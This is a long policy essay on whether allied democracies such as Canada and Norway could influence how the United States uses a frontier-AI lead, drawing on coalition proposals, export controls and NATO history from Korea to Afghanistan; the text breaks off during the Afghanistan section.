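# Whether allied democracies would have a say over an American AI advantage

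## What an American AI advantage is and what a say over it could mean

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. Nearly all of them now come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A government could use one to find flaws in an adversary's computer networks, sift intercepted messages or speed up weapons research. An AI advantage is a lead in this technology large enough to give its holder military, intelligence or economic power that others cannot match.

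In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries with the data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. They propose a coalition of democracies that would pool land, electricity, capital and supply chains to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals. Members would also approve one another's investments faster and do joint research on safety. A coalition could do all of this and still leave Washington to decide alone what happens when an American president wants to use a model against somebody. Whether allied governments such as Canada's or Norway's, or their voters, would have any part in that decision depends first on who controls the model.

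### Who controls a frontier model

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models as a service. A customer in Berlin sends a prompt to a data centre and gets a reply, while the company can change the model, watch for misuse or close the customer's account. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that such companies could cut weaker states off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

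Frontier AI developers hold their models' weights but often rent the machines that run them. Most do not own the chips they use, according to *Data on AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, where the host government can inspect them, tax them or cut their power. Those powers fall far short of letting that government decide what a model does in data centres elsewhere.

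The US executive branch has authority over both kinds of company, and export law is the crudest way it can use that authority. Just Security explains that a 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity the department thinks may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In June 2026 it sent one about two Anthropic models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the legal authority plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a person abroad types a prompt and reads the answer. Very few people need to agree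 before Commerce sends such a letter. Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the law required no review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reported.

An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for government review. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it tells agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber skills. It also invites developers to give the government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them, and to choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. But by July the administration was dictating who got access, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC, though the White House maintained that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The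 White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Because the test is classified, an allied government without clearance may be unable to check the test that put a model on the restricted list.

The executive branch is also a customer. Armed forces that buy a model can use it for work the public never hears about, and a seller that tries to set limits may be penalized. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk even while its model Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal concludes that it is still unsettled whether firms or the state should govern AI. Either way, Americans would be deciding on uses that could affect people in many other countries.

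### How far ahead the United States is

The United States has a large lead in computing power. Since 2022, 72% of new AI computing power has ended up there and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. America's partners are even further behind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI computing in 2025 at under 5%, and they know of no major AI chip cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, The Next Web (2026) reported. The exception to the American lead is manufacturing, where one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost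 every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The models themselves are harder to compare. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur's December essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports the latest ranking from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version of the test.

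In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index and put 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers. This change widened the gap between the top model and the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights) from 3 points to 12, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Developers cannot easily train a model to answer questions they have never seen, so the larger gap is probably the better guide. But good observers saw a much smaller gap earlier in the year. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model's lead at 2.7% in March, and in September the China specialist Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

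Estimates of the American lead agree more closely when they measure it in time. Epoch AI found that American developers built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average and never less than four. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in the spring of 2026.

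In cyber operations, a gap of months already makes a difference to what a state could do. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. On a second test, with 41 real flaws in browser software, the American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

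It is uncertain whether a lead of a few months amounts to an AI advantage in the full sense, since that depends on what a government can do in that time that others cannot later undo. For an ally, the size of the American lead over China matters less than how far the ally itself is behind the leading models. Segal counts three notable European models in 2024, against forty American and fifteen Chinese. Even if Chinese companies catch up with American ones next year, Italy will still be using a foreign model. Britain is a partial exception because Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, as both American and British, though its parent company is American.

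### Access, control, exit and voice

Access is permission to use or test a model, while control is power over what others do with it. The cyber tests show that a state can have extensive access without control. UK AISI and CAISI ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. British officials therefore know a good deal about what these models can do to a network, but that knowledge gives them no power over which networks the US military attacks. In principle, a state could also hold a right to block certain operations without ever using the model.

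In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond to an organisation that serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change its conduct, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could plausibly leave, but when leaving is easy, the people most likely to complain may leave instead.

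For an American ally, exit would mean switching to a European model or a Chinese open-weight one, closing American data centres on its soil or, at the extreme, leaving the alliance. On current scores, switching models would mean accepting lower quality. It would protect the ally against losing access to American models, but the United States could still use those models, perhaps in the ally's own neighbourhood, and only voice would help the ally influence that use.

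### Five levels of influence

Allies can have more or less of a say, and an invented case makes the degrees easier to tell apart. A US president is considering a cyber operation to disable the computers that run a hostile state's drone factories. An American AI model has found a way into those computers and written the plan. Canada supplied the intercepted messages that identified the network, sharing them through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The model runs in a data centre in Norway.

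Canada and Norway belong to NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states that treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. NATO makes its own decisions by consensus, but that rule does not apply to this operation because it is American. The president might also order it as a covert action, which US law defines as an operation meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American government's role. The law then requires the president to approve it in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, but not to tell Canada or Norway.

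The lowest level of say is being told afterwards. Canadian and Norwegian ministers learn of the attack the next morning, too late to stop it. They can protest, and they can make the next operation harder. Canada can withhold intelligence, and Norway can tighten the terms on which the data centre operates. Even late notice has some value, because a government that never learns of an attack cannot object to it.

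With advance notice, the two allies hear of a cyberattack two days ahead, after the president has decided on it. They can put their own banks and hospitals on alert for retaliation and plead for a delay, but neither has any right to halt the operation or withdraw its own contribution. An ally could wreck the attack by leaking the plan, since a cyberattack depends on surprise, but it would probably receive no notice of later operations.

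Consultation means the president asks for the allies' views while the decision is still open, but remains free to ignore them. Canadian analysts might know that the intercepts are out of date, or that the factory network also carries a hospital's traffic. Norway might argue that, as the host, it would be the first target of retaliation. Good arguments may change the president's mind, but if they don't, neither country can block the decision. Consultation is hard to distinguish from advance notice from the outside, because an official can ask for opinions after the order has been signed.

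A local veto lets each ally refuse the use of its own resources. Norway can bar the operation from the data centre, but the company then moves the job to Texas. Because most of the world's AI computing power is already in the United States, that refusal may barely hinder the president. Canada can forbid the use of its intelligence, which is a bigger obstacle if nobody else has the same intercepts, but American planners have already read them and know which network to look at. Neither ally can stop the attack unless its contribution is irreplaceable. Portugal supplied nothing in this example, so it has nothing to refuse, though retaliation against NATO members could reach Lisbon as easily as Oslo.

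An ally can stop the operation itself only if the decision is joint. The attack then cannot go ahead unless the United States, Canada and Norway all agree, wherever the model runs and whoever gathered the intelligence. How well this works depends largely on the agreement's wording and enforcement. A president could claim that the operation falls outside the agreement, or use a second model that the agreement does not cover, and a written promise would not physically prevent either. Defence planners have faced a version of this problem in nuclear sharing, under which some NATO allies host American nuclear bombs and provide the aircraft to deliver them. A joint decision also gives each country only the power to block. Norway could stop an attack that Canada thought vital to its own safety, and neither ally could make the United States launch one.

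At each of these levels, "Canada" and "Norway" mean a few ministers and officials. Their citizens don't necessarily gain influence when their governments do. Suppose the Norwegian prime minister holds a full veto, agrees to the attack in secret and never tells parliament. Norwegian voters then have less influence over the next operation than if their government had only learned of this one afterwards, announced it and had to defend its response at an election.

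## The case that an American lead serves allies without shared control

Some supporters of an American lead think it would serve allied citizens well even if their governments had no part in American decisions. A supporter could argue that American missile submarines have protected Denmark even though Danes have never voted on where they patrol. In their view, the United States would stay ahead of China in AI, supply its allies with the best models and help them defend their networks. An allied veto would add little to that protection and might hinder the response to an emergency.

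### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The best-known version of this case comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente" of democracies, a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. The members would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, build quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use the resulting lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to countries that backed their strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei hoped that adversaries would eventually stop competing and take the same deal. He compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology but gave recipients no say over American nuclear weapons.

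In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that if one country's military controlled powerful AI and nobody else had an equivalent, other countries could hardly defend themselves, as in a war between humans and mice. Among the actors that worried him, he ranked democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around the safeguards that stop armies and spies from turning on their own population, and he thought some of those safeguards were already eroding in some democracies. He still wanted to arm democracies with AI, in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A Danish minister might take a different lesson from the essay, since Denmark would be one of the countries that could hardly defend themselves.

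By June the entente had become a policy programme, set out in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would align their safety rules and spread AI's economic benefits faster, for instance by harmonising the approval of new medicines. For mutual defence, they would ensure the coalition had enough AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power, and share intelligence gathered with AI. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States.

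Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which reassures an ally only up to a point. Norway would still run its own courts and police, but a cyberattack that an American model plans for the American military is presumably an American affair, so the same clause leaves the president free to order it. Amodei lists many things that members should coordinate but names no council, vote or other procedure through which they would decide how the United States uses its own systems. He also doesn't explain who would judge whether a member had broken the rule against repression. The question would be most awkward if that member were the United States, and the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic over surveillance suggests that it could come up.

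### Versions from Anthropic, Carnegie and the White House

*2028* (2026), a paper by Amodei's company, Anthropic, sketches two possible futures, one good and one bad. In the good one, Washington has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. Democracies use the time to set norms for AI and to fix weaknesses in their computer networks. In the bad one, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese military hackers have got further into the infrastructure of most countries, and cheap Chinese data centres have spread through the poorer ones.

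In the good future, allies are suppliers, customers and partners in setting norms. The American lead attracts them, and they enlarge the market for American AI, which strengthens the lead. Neither scenario includes a United States that has a large lead and acts against its allies' wishes, which is when a say would matter most.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also put the United States in charge of their plan for pooling land, power and capital, but they pay more attention to what allies could get in return. They want a loose network and see no need for "a formal international structure". They compare the influence of countries that host data centres to that of oil producers in OPEC. They accept that allies have reason to doubt American reliability, but think American technology, capital and leadership are indispensable. Under their plan, governments could later agree on common standards for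 military and intelligence uses of AI, once the democracies had secured the supply chain. That order suits Washington better than its allies, who might get more by asking while the United States still needs their land and electricity.

The Trump administration puts less weight on democracy. The government website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, and promises the rewards to the American people. Officials expect other governments to put their own people first too, so they don't regard this as a slight to other countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, invited foreign governments to become partners "on behalf of your own nation and your own people" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

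Kratsios told the same summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, and he objected to bureaucracies and centralised control, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that the administration also fears Russia and China would shape any global rules, though it supports cooperation among like-minded countries.

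Partners would get "real AI sovereignty", which the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) defines as owning and using the best technology, with components from American suppliers. This could be a good deal for a country with no frontier developer. But a Dutch ministry could own the building and the chips and still depend on an American company for the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a locally run version falls behind without the provider's updates.

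Amodei dislikes this sales-led approach, at least when China is a customer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. His own plan gives allies no more of a vote than the administration's does.

### Whether the premises hold

The case rests on four premises: that an autocracy's lead would be worse for allied citizens than an American one, that shared control would slow decisions or expose secrets, that allied governments join by consent, and that American elections and courts restrain the president.

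There is good evidence that a Chinese lead would be worse. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control the population. Such repression has so far needed many willing people, and AI could remove that limit. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack on its own, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it. Allied citizens therefore have strong reasons to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. This preference doesn't show that allies can do without a say, because a coalition could in principle stay ahead of China and also give its members a vote. The comparison with China counts against shared control only if sharing control would end the coalition's lead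 or make it useless, so the argument depends heavily on the premise about speed and secrecy.

Multinational decisions can be slow. In June 2025, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report, an OpenAI data centre in Abilene, Texas received its first chips, and the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories". By December the Texas site was running about 100,000 advanced chips, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. Such delays could be dangerous in war, since Anthropic expects that a regime could field a new AI capability within weeks.

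But the speed of construction projects is a poor guide to how fast a few heads of government can decide on a military operation. Delay does the most harm when someone has to block an attack already under way. An operation like the one against the drone factories takes planning, and the president could ask allies to agree to it during that time. The worry about speed is therefore a good reason to leave emergency defence to Washington, but a much weaker reason to exclude allies from decisions about planned attacks.

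*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes two risks of spreading advanced AI beyond a small group of countries. A country that hosts a data centre could steal a model's weights, as Saudi agents stole sensitive information from Twitter in 2014 and 2015. If more countries had frontier models, everyone might also rush and neglect safety. Both risks are reasons to limit who holds the technology, which is a separate question from who votes on its use.

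The other risk is that an ally leaks the plan, since each extra government adds people who could do so. Yet the club that Winter-Levy describes would include the other Five Eyes countries, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It is hard to argue that a government is secure enough to hold the model weights but too likely to leak plans for an operation, although plans do pass through more politicians' offices than weights do.

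Allies' consent to joining the coalition counts for more than its critics might admit. States often join alliances without gaining command of their partners' weapons, and a parliament that approves such a treaty gives it democratic authority. How free the choice is depends on the alternative, and few governments would refuse the terms Amodei describes. He wants to make membership attractive "and the costs of remaining outside it clear", and he thinks a country three years behind in powerful AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

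Washington could also demand more from a country after it had joined. Winter-Levy describes a "strategy of leverage" in which the United States trades access to its chips for concessions on matters as remote from AI as UN votes or military bases. By December 2024, JD Vance, then vice president-elect, had said that American involvement in NATO should depend on the European Union loosening its rules for American social media platforms. And a parliament that votes to join in 2027 has not consented to each later use of the technology, such as a particular attack in 2031.

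American institutions do restrain presidents, and allies get some of the benefit without having to do anything. Congress can refuse to fund a reckless war, and voters who would have to fight it can punish the president who started it. Legal protection, however, mostly covers only Americans. The safeguards in *Policy on the AI Exponential* include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons because, Amodei argues, nothing justifies using them "against Americans". He also suggests that a court or legal review panel might hold an off switch for such weapons, which could help foreigners too. Under current law, foreigners abroad have little legal protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional limits on searches did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his houses in Mexico.

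Elections also work slowly. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for could begin and end between two presidential elections, and Danes and Canadians can't vote in those elections.

### Tegmark's objection to the race

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark thinks the entente would be a disaster whoever controlled it. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that developers are closer to building AI that matches people at essentially all mental work than they are to knowing how to control it. If the democracies race to build it, China will race too, and both will neglect safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. An allied veto over an American system would be worthless if the Americans could not control it themselves. Tegmark proposes that each country set binding safety standards out of self-interest, allow the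 AI tools that meet them, and hold back more general systems until their makers can show they can be controlled.

Amodei replies that democracies can't realistically stop, because the autocracies would carry on. He argues that denying chips to the autocracies would instead give democracies a few years, which they could use to build more carefully. Anthropic adds that a close race is the most dangerous kind, since each side is afraid to pause for testing. It also expects China to listen more on safety if the American lead is large. As of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results.

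This answer works only if the leader slows down, and nothing in the coalition plan would force it to. The plan also needs a lead of 12 to 24 months, but Epoch AI puts the average at seven. Amodei himself complained in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation he wanted.

The two men have moved closer on regulation since then. In 2024 Tegmark argued for testing AI the way drugs and aircraft are tested, and by June 2026 Amodei was calling for mandatory tests like those for aircraft, with a government power to block dangerous models. They still disagree about whether to race in the meantime. In a comment under *The Hopium Wars*, a reader traces this disagreement to whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate either risk. Canadians or Danes could reasonably weigh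 the two differently from an American president, but under the coalition plan the president would decide how fast the United States went.

### Ryan's objection to a closed coalition

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, accepts Amodei's account of the dangers but rejects his remedy. He argues that an engineered disease would spread to members and non-members alike, so preventing one would require inspectors to see what happens in countries outside the coalition. Those countries are unlikely to follow rules they had no part in writing. Ryan's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which were meant for rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI. He also wants a body with wider membership than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict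 them where necessary.

Supporters of the coalition have some good replies. Amodei would admit new members over time and hopes the whole world will eventually join. The nuclear precedent partly favours him, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years after the first bomb and let five states keep their weapons. Inclusive talks can also fail. Ryan himself recalls that in 2001, after a decade of work, the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying the ban on biological weapons. He takes this as a reason to start early, but with the Trump administration opposed to global governance, a UN body with power over American models looks out of reach for now. Amodei leaves room for a narrower deal with adversaries on biological weapons, because even dictatorships fear a massive bioterrorist attack.

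These replies deal with countries outside the coalition, which are Ryan's main concern. But his principle that those expected to comply with rules should help shape them also applies to members. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes some of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, would have to keep those machines from China to protect the coalition's lead. Dutch ministers could negotiate over the export rules, but they would have no vote on how the United States used that lead.

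## The case that allies shape American decisions from inside the alliance

Governments without a vote can still influence a decision. In the early Cold War, no other NATO member came close to American wealth or military power, but some political scientists argue that allied governments often changed American policy, even on war and nuclear weapons. If they are right, the lack of a council or vote in the plans for an AI coalition may matter less.

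Risse-Kappen (1995) made the best-known version of this argument in *Cooperation among Democracies*. Now writing as Risse, he describes how he arrived at it in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*. He came to research from a Catholic peace group in West Germany, where huge crowds protested in the early 1980s against new American nuclear missiles. The protesters blamed Washington, particularly Ronald Reagan. When Risse studied NATO's 1979 decision to deploy the missiles while offering to negotiate over them, he found that the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had been crucial at every step. West Germany kept a strong influence on the American position throughout the arms talks that followed. Risse began to wonder whether Europeans had shaped other American decisions too.

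### How an ally gets its way

Risse's explanation starts with how democracies see one another. After the Second World War, Britain and France could have feared the much stronger United States. They feared the Soviet Union instead because, in his account, they judged each power by how it governed at home and counted the Americans as "us". Democratic politicians are used to settling disputes by persuasion and compromise, and he thinks they do the same within their alliances. A president whose idea of "we" includes Germans and Norwegians will give some weight to their interests before they ask.

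This sense of community produces a habit of consultation. Officials ask allies for their views before making up their own minds, or they anticipate objections and adjust their plans. An ally can also appeal to the duty to consult, and the same habits make it seem improper to use superior military or economic strength to threaten a partner. Risse even writes that consultation among democracies means "codetermination", which sounds more like joint decision-making than ordinary consultation, and it matters a good deal which of the two the allies actually got.

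Allies can also cite domestic opposition. When a prime minister says that parliament will never accept an American plan, other elected politicians recognise the problem and don't take it as a threat.

Finally, allies can form coalitions with people inside the US government, whose officials rarely all agree. In the drone-factory example, a Canadian diplomat might learn that a State Department official already doubts the plan, and give that official evidence against it. Bures (1997) studied British and French influence in the 1950s and early 1960s in a master's thesis, *Cooperation within NATO*, and concluded that such coalitions mattered more than whether the weaker allies were united.

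### Korea and the nuclear test ban

In his book, Risse-Kappen looked for allied influence in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, the test ban negotiations of 1958 to 1963 and the Cuban Missile Crisis. All three involved vital American interests, at a time when nobody disputed American supremacy in the alliance. He added the Suez crisis of 1956 and his earlier work on the missiles. If allies succeed only when they are strong enough to insist, they should have achieved little in these cases. He used archives to reconstruct how each decision came about, a method called process tracing. The political scientist Robert Keohane urged him to take rival explanations more seriously.

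Risse finds that consultation with allies restrained Washington overall during the Korean War. He credits it with helping to stop the war spreading to China, prevent the use of nuclear weapons and conclude the armistice talks. In one small example, the State Department asked several allies in November 1950 about letting American pilots chase enemy aircraft a few miles into Manchuria. Senior American officials favoured the idea, but the allies objected and Washington dropped it.

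Allied influence over the use of nuclear weapons is less clear. At the end of that month President Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb was under active consideration, and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington. Truman told him privately that he would not use it without consulting Britain. Truman's advisers kept that promise out of the final communiqué, which mentioned only a desire to keep Attlee informed. The United States never used the bomb in Korea, but it is hard to know how much credit Attlee deserves, because Truman and his military chiefs had their own reasons to keep the war small, above all the fear of a Soviet attack on Europe while American forces were busy in Asia.

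Risse finds that the British "pushed and pulled" the United States towards a test ban agreement. Harold Macmillan, prime minister from 1957, pressed Eisenhower and then Kennedy for years, and in the spring of 1963 he persuaded Kennedy to join him in a new approach to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The treaty they signed that August still allowed underground testing, so Macmillan didn't get the full ban he wanted. Kennedy also wanted a treaty, though many American generals and senators had doubts. Macmillan therefore seems to have helped one side of an American argument rather than reversed American policy, which fits the coalition mechanism well. He also had something to trade, since Kennedy had wanted to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, for American tests in 1962.

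### Suez

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain and France wanted to retake the canal by force and remove Nasser, and they hoped for American support. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted a negotiated settlement. The governments talked for three months without either side changing its mind, though Dulles was ambiguous enough to give the British hope. By October Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, had decided that Dulles kept misleading him, and Britain and France hid their plans from Washington. On 29 October Israel invaded Egypt, as it had arranged with Britain and France. The two countries then demanded that the Israeli and Egyptian armies withdraw from the canal so that British and French troops could occupy it.

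Britain depended on American help to support the pound and secure its oil. Washington used financial pressure to make the allies give up the Suez Canal. Suez clearly failed as an attempt to influence the United States.

Risse thinks the Suez crisis still supports his theory. In his view, no supreme American interest was at stake, so Eisenhower could have only condemned the invasion at the United Nations. He argues that Eisenhower turned to coercion because close allies had deceived him, and he no longer felt bound by rules they had broken. Both sides then hurried to repair the damage. By 7 November Eisenhower was calling the affair a "family spat", and in December NATO adopted a report recommending earlier consultation. In 1958 Congress let the government share nuclear information with Britain, as Britain had wanted throughout the decade. The crisis instead led France to distance itself gradually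 from the United States, and President de Gaulle withdrew it from NATO's integrated military command in 1966.

The repairs to the relationship are good evidence that London and Washington valued it. Risse's account of Eisenhower's motives is less convincing, because the president had other reasons to be angry. The invasion undercut American protests against the Soviet attack on Hungary, which happened at the same time, and risked pushing Arab governments towards Moscow.

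The episode is also a weak test of the theory. If consultation shows the norm at work and coercion shows how allies react to a broken norm, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. *The Power Politics of Identity*, a dissertation on the same crisis, argues that a shared identity lasts only because a forceful kind of power holds it in place. If so, identity and power are not really rival explanations, which is a further problem for the theory.

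### Why a strong state might bind itself

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) relies less on identity and more on the leading state's own interest. A state that gains power by winning a great war can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to turn its lead into a lasting order that they accept. Weaker states will hesitate to join if they expect the leader to dominate or abandon them. The leader can reassure them by tying itself to them through institutions such as NATO. It gives up some freedom of action in the short term and gets cooperation that may outlast its advantage. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, which limits what the winner of an election can do to the losers.

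Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more believable. Because American politics is fairly open, allies can see a policy coming and argue against it. He calls these chances to influence policy "voice opportunities". An ambassador, for example, can lobby senators as well as the State Department. Deudney and Ikenberry describe American hegemony as "penetrated and reciprocal" for this reason. Many realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, expected the Western alliances to weaken after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry (1998) argued that binding institutions and American restraint explained why they had not.

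NATO's durability shows that allies found the bargain acceptable, but not that they influenced any particular decision. Norway could value American protection enough to stay in the alliance and still have no effect on any given American operation. Ikenberry himself accepts that Washington tried to lock other states into the postwar institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". Open politics also helps allies least when the decision is secret.

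The bargain also depends on an American government that wants it. In a February interview, Maben's *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (2026), Ikenberry said the Trump administration was actively trying to dismantle the order the United States had led for 80 years. He expected allies to distrust the next president too, because they now know a president like Trump can return. He thought Congress would have to limit how much a president can do by executive order to regain their trust. In *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), Walt, a realist at Harvard, calls the administration's strategy "predatory hegemony" because it uses America's position to extract concessions and displays of deference from both allies and adversaries. Risse had also become more pessimistic by 2016, and he accepts that the norms holding such a community together can erode.

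### The realist reply

Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the late Cold War, thought that smaller allies' contributions were useful to a superpower but not indispensable, so the superpower leading an alliance would make policy according to its own interests. Risse thinks his own cases refute Waltz, but less rigid realists can accept that allies sometimes win. They expect it when the outside threat is serious, when Washington fears losing an ally, or when the ally has something Washington needs on that issue, as Britain did with Christmas Island. Allies may also win because Washington doesn't much care about the outcome.

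Risse complains that this kind of realism can explain anything. If Kennedy had ignored the allies over Cuba, a realist could say that superpowers don't listen when their survival is at stake. Since he did worry about them, a realist can say that he needed to hold the alliance together. The complaint is fair, though Risse's own treatment of Suez has the same weakness. The two theories differ most clearly when Washington has strong views and can act without its allies, but consults them anyway. Iraq in 2003 and the withdrawal from Afghanistan both come close to this.

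### Iraq in 2003

In July 2002 the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service returned from Washington and reported that people there now saw military action against Saddam Hussein as inevitable. A few days later Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote to President George W. Bush that he would be with him "whatever". He then set out what would help build a coalition, including action through the United Nations and progress between Israel and the Palestinians. Blair gave his views early, but they were mostly about how to go to war rather than whether to.

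Blair got some of what he asked for. In September Bush took the matter to the United Nations, as both Blair and the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, had urged. Vice President Dick Cheney had been sceptical, so this looks like a success for an ally working with one faction in Washington. On 8 November the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which sent weapons inspectors back to Iraq. France, which could veto any resolution, had insisted on removing language that would have authorised force automatically.

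The allies had much less effect on the war itself. Early in 2003 Blair asked for a second resolution, mainly to win over his own party and parliament. Bush thought it unnecessary but agreed to try. France and Germany wanted to give the inspectors more time. The second resolution never had enough votes, the inspectors had to leave, and the invasion began on 20 March. Blair did get a promise from Bush to publish a peace plan for Israel and the Palestinians.

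Nine days before the invasion of Iraq, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told reporters that there were "workarounds" if British troops could not take part. Britain, which was supplying about 46,000 troops, was a clear example of an ally that was useful but not indispensable. The invasion still went ahead, from the south, when Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that Tony Blair had overestimated his ability to influence American decisions.

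A defender of Risse could reply that the allies were divided. Spain, Italy and Poland supported Bush, so he could believe he was acting with the community of democracies even as France and Germany objected. That makes Iraq a less clear test of Risse's argument, but allies will often disagree about a war.

### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

The allies were more united over how to leave Afghanistan. They had joined the war after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they expected to decide together when to leave. But the Trump administration negotiated with the Taliban in Doha without the allies or the Afghan government, though its envoy briefed NATO during the talks. In the agreement of 29 February 2020, the United States promised that all foreign troops, including those of its allies, would leave within 14 months. The allies had not signed the agreement, but they welcomed it the same day.

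The allies mostly wanted the withdrawal to depend on conditions, such as less violence and progress in peace talks. In November 2020 the Trump administration announced anyway that it would cut American troops to 2,500. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, warned publicly that leaving too soon or without coordination could have very serious consequences.

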